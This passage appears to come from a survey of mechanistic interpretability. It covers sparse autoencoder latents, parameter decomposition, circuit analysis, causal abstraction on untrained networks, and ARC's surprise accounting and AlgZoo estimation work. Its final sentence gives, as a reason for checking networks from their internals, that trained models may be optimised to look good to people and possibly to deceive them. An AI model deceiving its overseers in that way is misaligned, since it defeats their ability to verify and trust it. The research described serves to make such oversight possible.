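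The dense directions also change with depth. Those in layers 0 to 4 lie in roughly the same subspace, those in layers 10 to 22 share a different one, and those in the last few layers differ from both. The number of dense latents rises in the last two layers, where many of them help control the output.

Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents. One pair of latents reproduces most of the activations' direction of greatest variation, but the researchers could not say what it represents. They suspect some of the others are noisy mixtures of rarer features.

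They also warn that the autoencoder may find the right subspace but the wrong axes within it. If two variables p and q are both present on every token, a dictionary can describe them just as well with p + q and p − q. Sparsity helps pick out the true axes only when one variable is often absent.

### Always present and still separate

A variable can be present on every token and still be a separate part of the computation, just as the fuel level is always one part of a car's state. A group of dense directions would be holistic only if there were no available description in which they have separate roles.

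A simple calculation helps to tell these cases apart. Let f(p, q) be the model's output for two variables that are always present, and compare the effect of raising p at two values of q:

D = f(p + 1, q + 1) − f(p, q + 1) − f(p + 1, q) + f(p, q)

If f = 2p + 3q, then D is 0, because raising p always adds 2. If f = pq, then D is 1, because the effect of raising p depends on q. This looks like a failure of separability, but it disappears with better axes. If u = p + q and v = p − q, then

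pq = u²/4 − v²/4

and u and v each contribute a term of their own. If f came from a table of coin tosses, like the one for the lamp with twenty switches, D would vary without any pattern and no simple change of axes would help.

An experiment should vary the quantities in the dense subspace, alone and in combination, while keeping the state close to states that normally occur in the model. It should then search for straight or curved axes that make D small or at least predictable. If the search finds such axes, the dense directions divide into parts. If a thorough search finds none, the case for holistic computation becomes stronger, although someone might still find a better description later.

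Sun and colleagues did part of this. Their interventions mostly change one line at a time, which shows that some lines have specific effects but not how those effects combine. The test with fixed rescaling goes a little further, because it indicates that the uncertainty direction acts largely through the overall size of the state, to which every other direction also contributes. One can therefore describe the uncertainty direction's effect using that one number, without listing the other directions.

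### What the dictionary leaves out

Unlike dense latents, whatever is in the reconstruction error does not appear in the dictionary at all. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4. When they replaced the activations of one layer with its reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage done by the reconstructions with the damage done by setting the activations to zero. Setting them to zero does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

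Gao and colleagues also fitted a formula for how the error falls as the dictionary grows. The fit was much better when the formula included a constant error that remains however large the dictionary gets. With 32 latents active at a time, this constant is about 20% of the variation in the activations under the formula. They suggest that it could come from noise or from kinds of structure that a sparse dictionary does not capture. They also point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reproduce each state with a single latent. Such a dictionary would explain nothing, but it would have no reconstruction error, so the formula can't hold for every size.

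### Splitting the weights

Another family of methods, called parameter decomposition, splits a network's weights instead of its activations. The first, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in January 2025, and a successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, could handle larger networks. These methods recovered known mechanisms in toy networks, but nobody had applied them to a full language model until Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues decomposed one with four layers and 67 million parameters in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026).

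The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents, each of which reads the state along one direction and writes the result along another. A helper network estimates which subcomponents matter for each token. Removing the others, partly or completely and in any combination, should not change the output. The method requires this for any combination because two subcomponents can cancel. If one adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged even though each one affects it. Training therefore includes an adversary, a procedure that searches for the most damaging removal.

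The decomposed model uses about 10,000 subcomponents, of which it needs 205 on an average token. The table shows how well it predicts text. The last column gives the fraction of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same error.

| Version of the model | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
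| Unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with some importance | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The last column makes small losses look large, because a small improvement late in training takes a lot of computation. The adversary's results are a bigger problem. After 20 steps of search, the adversary had changed the predictions by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence, and after 160 steps by 25. Setting all the decomposed matrices to zero changes them by 67. Bushnaq and colleagues say that a decomposition need not withstand every such attack, but this decomposition clearly fails against the 160-step search.

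The method found two subcomponents that are active on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, even though it assumes that a network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input. One helps form the queries in an attention layer, the other helps form the keys, and together they direct attention to recent tokens. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced this attention in every head that had it, while removing any other query subcomponent had no noticeable effect.

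The attention score is a sum with one term for each pair of query and key subcomponents, so each pair's contribution can be described separately. The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent that is active on 16% of tokens, mostly punctuation and line breaks, to find earlier boundaries in the text. This computation runs on almost every token and is spread over several heads, but it still divides into parts.

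Other computations seem harder to explain with a few subcomponents. In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents that seem to explain this. Some carry the information that the princess is female, and the others respond to the verb "lost". With only these six active, the probability of "her" is 0.895, higher than in the original model. But when the adversary could vary the supposedly irrelevant subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. A more robust explanation needed 150 subcomponents, and the adversary still lowered the probability to 0.443.

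The six subcomponents show one way to get the right word, but they leave out much of how the model reaches it, including how it suppresses competing predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues do not try to explain all 150. Their diagrams of how the subcomponents influence one another are also incomplete, because nobody could calculate the model's output from them alone.

### Whether circuits are consistent and specific

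Researchers often explain how a model does a task by finding a circuit, a small set of units that the model needs for that task. If a circuit is a good description, most of its units should recur across examples of the task, and removing it should harm performance on that task more than on others. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested both properties in five language models on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions.

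For each example, they selected the 10% of units with the highest estimated importance. A task's circuit consists of the units selected in at least half of its 1,000 examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks (the layers of neurons between attention steps) as the units, and once with the individual neurons inside those blocks.

| Units | Share of one example's units that belong to the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another's |
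|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

The large units are consistent and the neurons are specific, but neither has both properties. Li and Subramani found that sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent, although one might expect them to have both properties.

A unit that every task needs will fail the test of specificity even if its function is clear. The subcomponents for recent tokens would probably fail for this reason. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 units belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen of them were feed-forward blocks, each with thousands of neurons, so different tasks may well use different directions within the same block. Addition was an exception. Removing the units found only in its circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy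 on the other tasks.

The circuit found also depends on the method used to estimate importance. Two methods gave circuits for the same task that shared only 23% of their combined heads and blocks, while one of those methods gave circuits for two different tasks that shared 56%. Some of the inconsistency may therefore come from the estimates rather than the model.

### Two readings of the residue

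All this could simply mean that present tools are not good enough. Sparse autoencoders can't reliably choose axes for variables that are always present, and circuits depend on the units and estimates used to build them. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to lack a simple structure until someone put the numbers in the right order. Several directions that once looked like errors now have roles that researchers have tested by intervention.

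It could also mean that the tools look for parts where there are none. All the decomposition methods above favour descriptions in which few parts are active at once, so they would probably return parts even from a network that had none. The six subcomponents behind "her" look convincing even though they are an incomplete set.

The choice between these readings depends partly on how far one takes the idea that models represent variables as directions. A lot of evidence supports the weak form of this idea, that models represent many variables this way. The strong form is that the whole computation consists of such directions, each with a meaning that a person can understand on its own, so that a long enough catalogue of them would describe the model completely. Evidence for the weak form is not evidence for the strong one, because researchers who search for directions will mostly find the cases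 that fit.

There are good reasons to doubt the strong form. Suppose a model represents shirts with nine directions, one for each of four sizes and five colours. A large dictionary can instead learn a separate direction for each of the twenty combinations. Each shirt then needs only one active latent instead of two, which lowers the sparsity penalty, but the dictionary hides the fact that the model represents size and colour separately. Other variables, such as a counter that records how many times a step has run, may have no meaning outside the procedure that uses them. Some knowledge may not be stored as a variable. For example, a route planner that compares thousands of routes can avoid a slow bridge without representing why the bridge is slow.

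But none of these examples is holistic. The shirts have a size and a colour, the counter has a function within its procedure, and the search algorithm explains the route planner. The examples show that a catalogue of directions can be the wrong kind of explanation, which is a reason to expect some residue even in a model that does divide into parts.

At present, the residue is stronger evidence that the tools are inadequate than that the computation has no parts. But anyone who blames every residue on the tools can never conclude that a computation is holistic. Their claim would be testable if they said in advance how much of a particular residue a better method should explain. The 150 subcomponents behind "her" would be a good test case, because Bushnaq and colleagues think that all of them probably play some role but have traced only the two main pathways.

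## Algorithms matched to untrained networks: when a standard is too easy to meet

Researchers use sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition to look for parts in a network. In causal abstraction, they start with a short algorithm and test whether the network carries it out. Atticus Geiger and colleagues brought this method to neural networks from earlier work on causal models. It seems well suited to distributed computations, because a step of the algorithm can be spread over any number of units. But researchers have also used it to match an algorithm to untrained networks with perfect scores.

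### Swapping a value between two inputs

Take a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. A researcher proposes that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. To test this, they pick a region of activation space that is supposed to hold S. They run the network on one input, the source, and record the region's value. Then they run it on another input, the base, but overwrite the region with the recorded value. If the proposal is right, the output should be the source's S plus the base's c.

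This swap is called an interchange intervention. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 2), the output should be 9 + 3 = 12, although the inputs themselves sum to 6 and 11. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

Suppose the network has two hidden units:

u = a + b + 2c

v = a + b − 2c

output = 0.75u + 0.25v

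The base gives the state (9, −3) and the source gives (13, 5). The table shows the results of several swaps, along with those for a second source, (0, 1, 1).

| Swap | Output with source (4, 5, 2) | Output with source (0, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit u | 9 | 1.5 |
| Unit v | 8 | 6.5 |
| Average of u and v | 12 | 4 |
| Prediction if the network adds a + b first | 12 | 4 |
| Prediction if the network adds b + c first | 8 | 3 |

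The average of the two units holds S, though neither unit does alone. Replacing the average while keeping the difference between the units changes the base's state to (15, 3), and the output is 12. The result of swapping v happens to match the rival algorithm for the first source but not for the second, so researchers need to test many pairs of inputs before trusting a score.

In larger networks, a computer searches for the region by training an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the state in new coordinates. Each variable of the algorithm gets its own coordinates. After the swap, reversing the map turns the result back into ordinary activations. In the example, the map replaces u and v with their average and half their difference.

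S is therefore a part even though no unit holds it, so the method seems to allow explanations whose parts are not localised. Most researchers use only linear maps, which amount to choosing new straight axes. The definition of causal abstraction does not require the maps to be linear, and since networks represent some quantities on circles and curves, it seems reasonable to allow curved coordinates too.

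### How a map can do the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task, so a match doesn't show which algorithm a network uses.

The theorem has five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts and digital images are. Different inputs must produce different states in every layer. Each possible output must be reachable from some state of every layer. The network needs enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer. The network must also give the right answers. Sutter and colleagues also prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly produce different states for different inputs, provided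 they calculate with exact numbers.

The two-unit adder fails the second assumption, because the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) give the same state. No map can match it to the algorithm that adds b and c first. If b + c is set to 7, that algorithm gives 8 for the first input and 9 for the second, but the network must give the same output for both because its state is the same.

When a network keeps its inputs apart, the proof works roughly as follows. The map gives each state an ID number and writes it in every coordinate. Suppose the base becomes (17, 17) and the source (42, 42). Each coordinate now identifies the whole input, so one can read any variable of any algorithm from it. Swapping the first coordinate gives (42, 17), which no ordinary input produces. The reversed map can therefore send (42, 17) to any unused state, including one from which the network outputs 12. To match the algorithm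 that adds b and c first, the map only has to send (42, 17) to a state that leads to 8.

The network contributes very little to this match. The map has in effect stored the algorithm's answer for every swap.

### Perfect scores on random weights

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. In one task, a small network receives two pairs of items, each item made of four numbers, and must determine whether the pairs either both match or both differ. The trained network was over 99% accurate. With linear maps, the algorithm that checks each pair separately scored much lower in the third layer than in the first. With a more powerful map, it scored nearly perfectly in every layer, which removed the apparent evidence about where the network stores the results of those checks. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on networks with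 random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

One algorithm, which copies the first item and does everything else in a single step, scored near 50% with every map. The map could fit this algorithm on 1,000 training examples, scoring above 99%, but on 1.28 million it never scored above 55%. Sutter and colleagues conclude that their map was probably too small for the complicated function that the proof requires.

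They also tested Pythia language models on a task about names. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and the text continues "Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Of the four model sizes they tested, only the two largest, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned this task. Yet the nonlinear map reached 100% on untrained models of every size. For the two smaller sizes, it did worse on the fully trained models than on the untrained ones.

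The theorem does not cover these untrained networks, because they fail the task. They can still pass the test because every swap sends the state through the map and back, so the map can produce a state that leads to the right name. In the 410-million-parameter model, the most powerful map scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Scores with linear maps followed the model's progress much more closely.

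### Counting the explanations that fit

The matches on random networks depend on elaborate maps, but many explanations can fit the same network even when the maps are simple. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to search exhaustively.

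They first looked for circuits that still compute XOR when the rest of the network is removed, and found 85 that do so perfectly. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each in which every unit acts as a logic gate, for a total of 45,543.

They then started from the algorithms. One can compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second". Méloux and colleagues tested these two algorithms and found 159 ways of placing them in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Two algorithms therefore fit the same network, whereas researchers had attributed Clock and Pizza to different networks.

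As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Under 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these counts, but only up to four gates.

XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little noise the researchers added, so it is easy to fit in many ways. A task with more varied inputs would rule out more candidates. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem is not confined to logic gates.

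They point out that someone who wants an explanation only for prediction and control may not mind having several. This is a fair answer when each explanation correctly predicts the results of its own interventions. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know which algorithm the network uses, because different algorithms get the same perfect score on the test.

### Putnam's rock

Philosophers met much the same problem decades earlier. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. An open system, such as a rock, is exposed to its surroundings, and Putnam assumed that it never returns to exactly the same physical state.

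Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock passes through physical states r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄ in turn. If A means "r₁ or r₃" and B means "r₂ or r₄", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, like the automaton. Grouping the rock's states differently would match it to a different automaton. If this is enough for implementation, we learn almost nothing about a brain or a computer when we are told that it implements a particular computation.

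David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that an implementation must also support counterfactuals. The system has to make the right transitions from states it could have been in, as well as from those it passed through. Putnam's grouping covers only the rock's actual history.

Chalmers then argued that even this condition is too weak. If a system has the right inputs and outputs and keeps a record of its inputs, one can group its states to fit any automaton with the same behaviour. This result closely resembles the theorem of Sutter and colleagues, who assume that the network does the task and that its states preserve the whole input. Interchange interventions already test counterfactuals, and the unlimited map passes that test.

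His remedy was to give the states structure. Each state of the automaton becomes a list of smaller states, each smaller state must belong to a distinct part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the rules require. This prevents one record from standing for everything, and is very close to the separability requirement.

A stricter form of causal abstraction, which requires each variable to have its own set of units, offers similar protection. Researchers relaxed this requirement because networks often spread variables over shared units. So the alignment map that lets the method handle these variables also makes the unlimited version trivial.

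### Limiting the map

An obvious fix is to allow only simple maps, and the results on Pythia give some support for using linear ones. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't justify this choice formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn some of the task.

Requiring the map to be linear does not guarantee a single answer either. If we add a third unit, w = a, to the adder and give it no effect on the output, a linear map can express the state in the coordinates b + c, a and c. For the base (1, 2, 3), replacing b + c with 7 and keeping a and c changes the state to (11, −1, 1), which gives the output 8, the same as the rival algorithm. The same map works for every pair of inputs. The map for a + b still works too, so the network matches both algorithms perfectly.

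The linear maps in the Pythia experiments were more restricted because they kept all the axes at right angles. No map of that kind matches the rival algorithm exactly. Swapping along the direction that reads b + c gives about 6.8 instead of 8 when w is a, but 7.97 when w is 10a. Since w doesn't affect the output in either case, a unit that plays no role in the answer can determine which algorithm appears to fit.

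Limiting the map brings back the separability requirement in a weaker form. A variable can span many units, but it must have its own directions in activation space. Weekdays arranged in a circle meet this requirement, because one variable can occupy a whole plane. The angle of a rotating point and its distance from the center would not count as two variables, because no choice of straight axes separates them.

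### Testing the map on new inputs

The map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, so one could require it to work on inputs it was not trained on. In the original experiment on names, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer match the algorithm to the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map still scored perfectly and the linear one reasonably well.

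This is probably the most useful repair, because it separated the trained network from the random one without requiring linear variables. It also does not bring back separability, since a single rule for the whole state, such as "add 60 degrees to the angle", can generalise.

The strength of this test depends on how different the new inputs are. In the task with four items, the test items were newly drawn random numbers, and complex maps still scored over 80% on random networks. Presumably the maps had learned to do the comparison themselves. Testing generalisation also can't distinguish between the two algorithms that match the three-unit adder, since both maps work for every input.

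### Charging for the map

Another fix is to count the length of the map as part of the explanation. If a, b and c are digits, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs of base and source inputs. The sum can take 28 values, so recording one sum takes about 4.8 bits, and a table of the right answer for every swap takes about 4.8 million bits. The map that uses the average of u and v needs only a few coefficients.

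Because the table follows a rule, a map could instead store the algorithm and calculate each entry when needed. This map would be far shorter, but it would still have to contain the algorithm and a way to recover the input from the network's state. A map needs neither of these if the network itself does the calculation.

Judging an explanation by its length does not in itself require it to have separate parts. The integral that describes a whole layer in the modular addition networks would score well, although the units have no separate jobs. But length depends on the language used, and explanations by parts will be shorter in a language with short names for sparse or low-dimensional components. Researchers had proposed similar penalties for complexity in probes, and Sutter and colleagues note that the debate over how complex a probe may be was never settled. Small differences in length are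 also weak evidence. Méloux and colleagues ask whether one should reject a completely different explanation because it has one more node.

### Requiring parts that compose

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) explicitly reintroduce separability. They want an explanation to have parts that can be described individually and that combine to give the behaviour of the whole. They represent a model as a wiring diagram and the function each box computes. The explanation of each box must be enough to reconstruct its function to within a chosen error, so an explanation that only gets the final output right is not sufficient.

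Among the explanations that meet this condition, they prefer the shortest:

total length = wiring + functions in the boxes + interpretation of the boxes

They then look for ways to rewrite the diagram with simpler boxes while preserving what the model does. A rewrite that saves 500 bits on the wiring and functions is an improvement if it adds 200 bits of interpretation, but not if it adds 600, even though the model itself has become shorter.

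This approach addresses the theorem by first simplifying the model and then looking for algorithms in the result, rather than choosing an algorithm and searching for a map that fits it. An elaborate map would also add to the effort of interpretation. But nobody can reliably measure that effort, which depends on what the reader already understands. The proposal also has not yet been tested in an experiment on trained and random networks like the one on Pythia.

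Gauderis and colleagues cite a result that gives them reason to expect that suitable parts exist. Any function a computer can calculate efficiently splits into smaller functions, each with only a few inputs, and the number of these smaller functions grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. There could still be far too many for a person to follow, and a network that computes the original function need not compute it in those steps.

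The requirement is also weaker than it sounds if a diagram may have just one box. The rotating point would pass with a single box labelled "turn by 60 degrees", which most defenders of separability would not call a decomposition. The lamp with twenty switches would also pass, with one box containing its whole table of settings. Gauderis and colleagues accept that some models may have no simpler form. A researcher whose search fails would still have to work out whether the model has no simpler form or the search missed it.

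## A 432-parameter network: a numerical test of full understanding

Gauderis and colleagues want an explanation to be short and to consist of parts that fit together. Researchers have also proposed two standards that score explanations numerically and require them to be short, but don't require them to divide the network into components. Nobody seems to have met the stricter standard for one network with only 432 weights.

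In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small transformer to pick the largest of several numbers, then wrote several proofs that each give a lower bound on its accuracy. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for ways to check an AI system's safety from its internals, supported this work. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares the proofs by their length and by how close their bounds are to the true accuracy.

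A proof that checks every possible input gives the tightest bound but is very long. A lower bound of 0% on accuracy takes almost no proof but is useless. Between these extremes, someone who knows how the network works can skip cases. Understanding therefore shows up as a shorter proof of the same bound, or a tighter bound from a proof of the same length. Yip and colleagues used the same idea for their bound on a layer's error.

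### Counting surprise

ARC's own standard, surprise accounting, measures both things in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a coin landing heads carries one bit and something with a 75% chance carries about 0.415. The score of an explanation is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts the coincidences in the explanation, such as a weight happening to have the right sign. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is, given the explanation.

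ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The inputs feed into two similar halves, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations. The table shows what explaining this requires.

| What the explanation points out | Bits spent on it | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
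| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four possible inputs, so knowing that the last gate is an OR makes each of the 256 results less surprising. The pattern of NOT gates makes the two halves tend to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE from 75% to about 78%. Describing this pattern takes 15 bits and reduces the total surprise by only slightly more than that. But together with the pattern of ANDs and ORs, it implies that one half always computes the opposite of the other, so the final OR always outputs TRUE and no surprise remains.

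ARC considers an understanding full when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to produce the behaviour. This circuit's builder chose one half at random and derived the other from it, so there is no further pattern to find unless one arose by chance. With 23 bits, gates chosen by coin toss would fit the explanation about once in eight million tries.

A lookup table can be a good enough explanation by this standard if no other explanation has a lower total. The table for the lamp with twenty switches qualifies because nothing shorter reproduces it. A holistic computation could therefore count as fully understood, although the separability requirement rules this out.

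### From proofs to revisable estimates

ARC thinks that proofs will not work for large networks. A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, even those irrelevant to the behaviour. Suppose we add up a hundred errors, each +1 or −1. If the errors are unrelated, their sum is typically about 10 in size, but a proof that can't rule out that they all have the same sign must allow for 100. To give a tighter bound, the proof has to show that the errors have no common structure, which is notoriously difficult. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although treating the digits as random suggests it.

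ARC therefore makes a best guess by assuming that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out. For example, a circuit might output "(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)", where each of the three inputs is true half the time. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so the first guess is that the output is true 1/16 of the time. Once someone notices that x₂ appears in both brackets, the guess rises to 1/8, which is correct.

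Newly found structure can overturn such an estimate, but not a proof. ARC hopes a thorough search for structure will make its estimates robust, but there is no settled way to tell whether a search was thorough enough.

Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, made an estimate of this kind for a transformer that finds the largest of ten numbers. He represented each uncertain quantity by ten values and treated many quantities as independent. On average, the network gave the right answer a probability of 0.99990, and he estimated this average as 0.99992. When he added random noise to the weights, his estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. He strongly suspected that his argument used more bits of surprise than ARC's standard allows, so the close estimate does not establish full understanding.

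### Ten parameters and thirty-two

ARC calls an estimate of a network's performance mechanistic if it is deduced from the network's structure rather than generalised from examples. In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, to test methods of making such estimates. The ones ARC has studied most are recurrent networks that read a sequence of random numbers and report the position of the second largest.

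The smallest of these has two hidden units, reads two numbers and has ten parameters. ARC's analysis of it led to a hand-made version that is always right:

p_new = max(0, x − p + q)

q_new = max(0, −x + p − q)

Both units start at zero. At the end, the first position gets the score p − q and the second gets q − p. If the numbers are 2 and 5, the state goes from (2, 0) to (3, 0), so the first position scores higher, which is correct because 2 is the second largest. If they are 2 and 1, the state ends at (0, 1) and the second position scores higher.

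The trained network does almost the same. The difference between its two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ change between six regions of the input plane. In four of the regions, we only need to know which coefficient is larger. In the other two, the coefficients must be equal, and they are, to within about one part in 2,048. The mismatch slightly tilts the boundary between the two answers, so the network gets a thin wedge of inputs wrong. The wedge covers one part in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. Measuring an error rate this low by sampling takes tens of thousands of runs.

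The explanation uses 14 bits to check the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 to compare coefficients, and 22 for the two near-equalities. Almost no surprise remains, so the total is about 40 bits. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimisation in training, which probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable claiming full understanding, although it checked the regions one at a time. The number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length, so this approach soon becomes infeasible.

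The next network reads three numbers, has four hidden units and 32 parameters, and is 98.5% accurate. ARC used approximate symmetries among its weights to reduce the number of cases. The resulting estimate is about as efficient as sampling, and ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure in this case.

### Five units that can be read

The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden units and reads ten numbers. It has 16 weights for the incoming number, 256 between hidden units and 160 for the output, and is right 95.3% of the time. Five of its units form small circuits that are nearly isolated from the rest. Four of them follow these rules approximately:

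u₂_new = max(0, u₂ + u₄)

u₄_new = max(0, x − u₂ − u₄)

u₆_new = max(0, u₂ − x)

u₇_new = max(0, u₂ + u₄ − x)

The table shows what they do when the first three numbers are 3, 5 and 4.

| Number read | u₂ | u₄ | u₆ | u₇ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The sum of u₂ and u₄ is the largest number so far. After the last step, u₇ plus the latest number also equals the largest so far, 5, while u₆ plus the latest number equals 4, the largest number other than the second. Leaving out the second number lowers the maximum from 5 to 4, so the second number must be the largest and 4 the second largest. The fifth readable unit gives the maximum with a different number left out.

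ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten of these maxima and is right 99% of the time. But it needs 22 hidden units, and the trained network has only 16, so the trained network must work differently. Most of the other 11 units are densely connected, and ARC could not match most of the trained units to units in the hand-made network. The rules above are also approximate, and their errors matter more for more complicated units. ARC concludes that it understands something about the network but cannot use that understanding to estimate the network's accuracy adequately.

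### A spiral path and a small offset

Readers of AlgZoo worked on the problem in the comments. One fitted the activity of four units with a formula that uses only the largest number so far, the second largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. The fit had an R² of 0.992, but the other units and much of the mechanism remained unexplained.

Martin Keane simplified the inputs by setting every number except the two largest to zero, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%. He learned less from removing units from the network, because almost every removal greatly reduced its accuracy.

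In February 2026 he offered a geometric account of the hidden state. As the network reads the sequence, its state moves along a spiral, and the output weights convert the final angle into scores for the positions. The main spiral has the same shape whether the largest number comes before or after the second largest. Since the network has to tell these two cases apart, its final states differ by a small offset:

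state (largest first) = state (second largest first) + f(m) − f(s)

Here m is the position of the largest number and s is the position of the second largest. The offset lowers the score of m and raises the score of s, whichever comes first. It is about a quarter the size of the main spiral and roughly traces its own spiral, in about two dimensions that largely overlap with those of the main one.

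This account describes all 16 units together, so the difficulty of reading 11 of them individually does not affect it. A defender of separability can still point out that the offset is a sum of one term per position.

Another commenter then asked whether Keane could turn the account into a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy. Keane would need to deduce the correlations from the weights instead of observing them, but he seemed to be getting close.

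Keane next used the fact that a unit of the form max(0, z) either passes z on or outputs zero. If we know which units are active at every step, each step is linear, and we can multiply the steps into a single matrix. He reported that the pattern of active units is quite stable after a large number arrives. For each pair of positions of the two largest numbers, he calculated a matrix for the steps that follow. This resembles fixed-point analysis, except that the linear description is exact as long as the same units stay active.

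| | Largest number first | Second largest first |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the matrix's largest eigenvalue | 0.76 to 1.05 | 1.37 to 2.91 |
| Variation in the scores | 94–98% in three dimensions | 87–93% in one dimension |

The state behaves quite differently in the two cases, but two or three dimensions can describe most of its effect on the answer.

Estimating the accuracy would take several more steps. Keane's calculation starts from known patterns of active units, which someone would have to derive from the weights. The estimate would also have to include the other eight numbers. According to Keane, the network makes no mistakes without them, so an estimate based only on the two largest numbers would be 100% and would miss the whole 4.7% error rate. One would then have to calculate how often, over all random sequences, the other eight numbers disturb the state enough to rank a wrong position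 first. No one in the exchange produced such a figure.

Nobody appears to have met the challenge since. When ARC announced a contest on random networks in May 2026, it wrote that good estimation methods for trained networks are hard to design "even for tiny models". One of its researchers, in a personal account of ARC's agenda, admits that they do not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem that involves identifying structure and using it in an estimate.

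### Competing with sampling

For the 432-parameter network, ARC's goal is to estimate the accuracy as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. This is easier than reaching full understanding in the sense of surprise accounting, but ARC says that even this would be a major breakthrough.

Running the network on 10,000 random sequences typically estimates its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. Each run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so a mechanistic method would have to get equally close using the same total, about 29 million. Someone could get close by luck, for instance by guessing 95%, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights to produce many variants of the network and averaging the squared error of the estimates over them.

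ARC's *Competing with sampling* conjectures that this is possible for every kind of network, if the method is given a suitable explanation roughly no longer than the network's weights. ARC calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, while a naive estimate gives 50%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 samples. With an explanation showing that only the first ten bits matter, checking the 1,024 combinations of those bits gives the exact answer.

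ARC requires the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network, because an explanation for a single question could simply state the answer.

A mechanistic method may run the network on some inputs, but it may not assume that other inputs behave the same way. Suppose we expect the lamp with twenty switches to be on for half of its settings, and we find it on for all of the first hundred we try. Sampling would now give an estimate close to 1, while a mechanistic estimate would rise only from 0.5 to about 0.50005 until someone supplied a reason why the lamp should be on. This seems a strange way to learn about a lamp, but ARC's researcher defends it for trained networks because training has optimised them to look good to us, and possibly to deceive us.

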